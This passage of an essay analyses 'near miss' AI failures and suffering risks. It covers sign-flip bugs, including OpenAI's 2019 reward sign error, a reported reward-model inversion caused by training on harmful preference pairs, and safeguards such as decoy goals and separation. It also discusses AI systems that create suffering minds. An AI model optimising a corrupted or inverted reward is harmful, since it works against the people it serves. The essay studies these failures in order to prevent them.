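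His SignFlip scenario applies the same mistake to an AI with a perfect description of human values, V. A cosmic ray or a programming error changes V to −V, and the AI then brings about whatever people would hate most. In the example with outcomes worth 1 to 10, we can compare the reversed goal with an unrelated one that is equally likely to favour any of the ten.

| Measure | Reversed goal | Unrelated goal | Which looks closer |
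|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the code | One symbol | A new formula | Reversed |
| Information about human values | All of it | None | Reversed |
| Correlation with human scores | −1 | 0 | Unrelated |
| Regret with a free choice | 9 | 4.5 on average | Unrelated |

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the reversed goal also typically does far worse than an arbitrary one. A reversed sign is therefore a counterexample to premise 3 if we measure the gap between goals by counting changes to the code, but not if we measure it by correlation. Counting changes is a better guide to how easily an accident could produce a goal.

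Reversing an AI's goal does more harm the more completely that goal describes what people care about. If the original goal left out insects, an AI that maximised its opposite would have no reason to torment them. Tomasik notes that persuading people to care about insects could therefore backfire if the goal were later reversed.

OpenAI has already had a bug of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a code change flipped the sign of a language model's reward, which came from human ratings. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the model close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers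 were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

The bug did little damage because the model could only write text. The text was worse than gibberish only because the rest of the system worked.

Training data can reverse preferences too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others. The researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, and an inversion in seven domains isn't the exact negative of human values. But checking the code for a sign error would not have prevented it.

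### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst goals

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an article on the mathematics and AI website Arbital, proposes that developers keep an AI's design far from any design that would cause a "hyperexistential" catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. Two designs are close if a simple mistake could turn one into the other, so an AI that maximises V, a measure of what humans value, is very close to one that minimises V. An AI that represents V also identifies the outcome people fear most, which shows anyone who wants to extort the AI what to threaten.

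A decoy could limit the harm from a flipped sign, but it can fail in two ways. Developers could have the AI maximise V + W, where V is the intended goal and W makes printing a certain meaningless number on paper the worst possible event. If the sign of the whole goal flipped, the AI would fill the universe with copies of that number, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. But before any flip, the AI might realise that nobody would have a reason to print the number if its goal didn't mention it. It would then leave W out of its successor's goal. The decoy also fails if an error reverses only V.

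A neater safeguard against a flipped sign uses multiplication. Let U score outcomes from 0 to 1, and let X be a harmless switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximises X × U sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If the sign flips, the AI minimises X × U, so it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible. This protects only against an error in the sign of the whole product, not against one inside U.

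Arbital's deeper solution is to restrict early AIs to specific tasks and never give them a complete description of human values. People who label examples for the AI would give death and anything worse than death the same label, "bad". Since the AI's goal wouldn't distinguish torture from extinction, reversing the goal wouldn't make the AI favor torture over extinction. The AI would also avoid affecting the world in ways its operators hadn't approved.

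The drawback is that early AIs couldn't aim to learn human values in general, so developers would give up much of the benefit of an AI that keeps learning what people want as it works. A reader of the article adds that an AI that treats all these outcomes alike would have no preference if it had to choose between them. Another reader doubts that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they hate, because finding out whether someone values being free of pain means comparing it with being in pain.

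Current language models have already learned from human writing what people fear, so separation would have to apply to what their goals refer to, not to what they know.

### How likely such an error is

A goal with the wrong sign is catastrophic only if nearly everything else about the AI is right. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion prompted by OpenAI's mistake, one commenter points out that the AI would need a correct description of human values to minimise them. With a poor description, it would just use us for fuel and building material.

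Another commenter argues that people would notice in time, because an AI that started with no knowledge and trained on the reversed goal would go wrong while still too weak to stop people from turning it off. This commenter gives less than a one in a million chance that such an AI would kill everyone before anyone noticed, and avoids a lower figure partly out of caution about tiny probabilities. Someone else in the discussion lowers their estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000.

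The argument from timing is weaker if an AI is already capable when it receives its goal. OpenAI's model could write fluently before the bug, and developers still usually train a model on a large amount of text before they shape its behaviour. But the second commenter thinks a sign error could be dangerous if developers insert an exact formula for human values and the model takes it literally, and developers don't insert such a formula.

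Even a tiny chance of flipping the sign of an AI's goal could matter if the outcome were bad enough. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain only a millionth of all possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, whereas one with the opposite goal could create all possible suffering. On these numbers, the risk outweighs the benefit if the chance of a flip is more than one in a million. If the chance is 1 in 30,000, the expected loss is about 33 times the largest possible gain.

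The millionth is only an illustration, and Tomasik doesn't conclude that caring about suffering does harm overall. He suspects that it does good, at least among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure that writing this concern into an AI's goal would do good.

MisconfiguredMinds doesn't depend on such an exact coincidence, but it does require an AI that can build minds on a vast scale and either can't tell that they are suffering or doesn't care. A commenter on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* doubts that developers who did, say, 95% of the necessary alignment research would be reasonably likely to end up with either scenario, and asks for a more realistic example.

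### Whether an indifferent AI would leave the universe empty

An AI that cares only about paperclips might still create minds because they are useful. Pain evolved in animals because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might build workers that feel pain if this were the most efficient way to control them. It might also run detailed simulations of people to study psychology, or of evolution to learn how common other civilisations are. If the simulated people and animals were conscious, their suffering would be real, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to prevent it.

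Tomasik acknowledges that this could reverse his ranking. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough of our values to avoid creating minds in the worst agony, while a paperclip AI would have no such restraint. If making paperclips took enough suffering workers to lower the value of the paperclip AI's favourite future from 0 to −9, that AI would do more harm than the near-miss AI in the table.

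Matching human goals more closely wouldn't necessarily prevent suffering either. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with our current values could make their flaws permanent, and people already raise and kill tens of billions of animals a year for food. Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI that values happiness and opposes suffering but refuses to delay colonising space. It might use robots that suffer to do this, because by one estimate each second of delay would lose 10¹⁴ potential lives.

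Whether an AI with slightly wrong goals would be worse than an indifferent one depends on how many minds each would create and how it would treat them. Nobody has good estimates of either, partly because nobody knows how simple a program could be and still suffer.

### Suffering weighed against extinction

Even if we knew exactly how many minds would suffer, people could disagree about whether extinction would be better. Sotala and Gloor offer a simple count in which a mostly happy life is worth +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and no life 0. If a near miss filled the universe with minds and 30% of them were unhappy, the average life would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the outcome would be better than an empty universe. Someone who gave suffering three times as much weight would get 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and would prefer the empty universe.

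Others believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view, an AI that made almost everyone happy but tortured a single mind might do more harm than one that killed everyone painlessly. But people who believe this can also object strongly to killing anyone who wants to live. Sotala and Gloor argue that almost every plausible moral view gives some reason to prevent vast suffering, and that the views differ mainly on what people should give up to prevent it.

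### What partial success would mean for alignment work

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a government raises no money from a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most from a rate somewhere in between. There would be almost no near misses if nobody did alignment research, because AIs would have goals like making paperclips, and none if the research succeeded perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Until research passes that peak, further progress makes a near miss more likely, so someone who cared only about near misses might want alignment research to stop.

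However, the curve leaves out every other way an AI could do good or harm. Imagine that more research lowers the chance of an indifferent AI by 10 percentage points, raises the chance of an aligned one by 9 and raises the chance of a near miss by 1. If an empty universe is worth 0, success is worth S and a near miss is worth −N, then:

change in expected value = 0.09 × S − 0.01 × N

The research makes things worse only if a near miss is more than nine times as bad as success is good. Classical utilitarians would consider that a demanding condition. For someone who sees no value in creating happy lives, the value of success, S, is close to zero, and even a small chance of a near miss could outweigh the benefit. But if an indifferent AI would also cause suffering, worth −w, the value of the research rises by 0.1 × w, which could change that person's mind.

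Sotala and Gloor take the danger of near misses seriously but still recommend general alignment research. Most people don't want vast suffering, so an aligned superintelligence should prevent it, including suffering that other AIs or people would cause. A commenter on *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* also expects alignment research to reduce these risks on balance, but doesn't claim to have a watertight argument. Another participant worries that more closely aligned AIs might create many more sentient beings, some of whom could suffer.

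Stopping the research also wouldn't make future AIs indifferent to people. Developers would keep training models on human writing and ratings because that makes the models useful, so any goals the models had would probably still refer to human concerns. If near misses are the main danger, abandoning alignment research halfway could leave us close to the peak of Tomasik's curve.

Tomasik thinks anyone worried about near misses could probably do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding a range of terrible outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good outcome. Sotala and Gloor suggest, for example, giving the AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. But if the fallback goal were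 to reduce suffering, a rival AI could threaten to create suffering unless it got its way.
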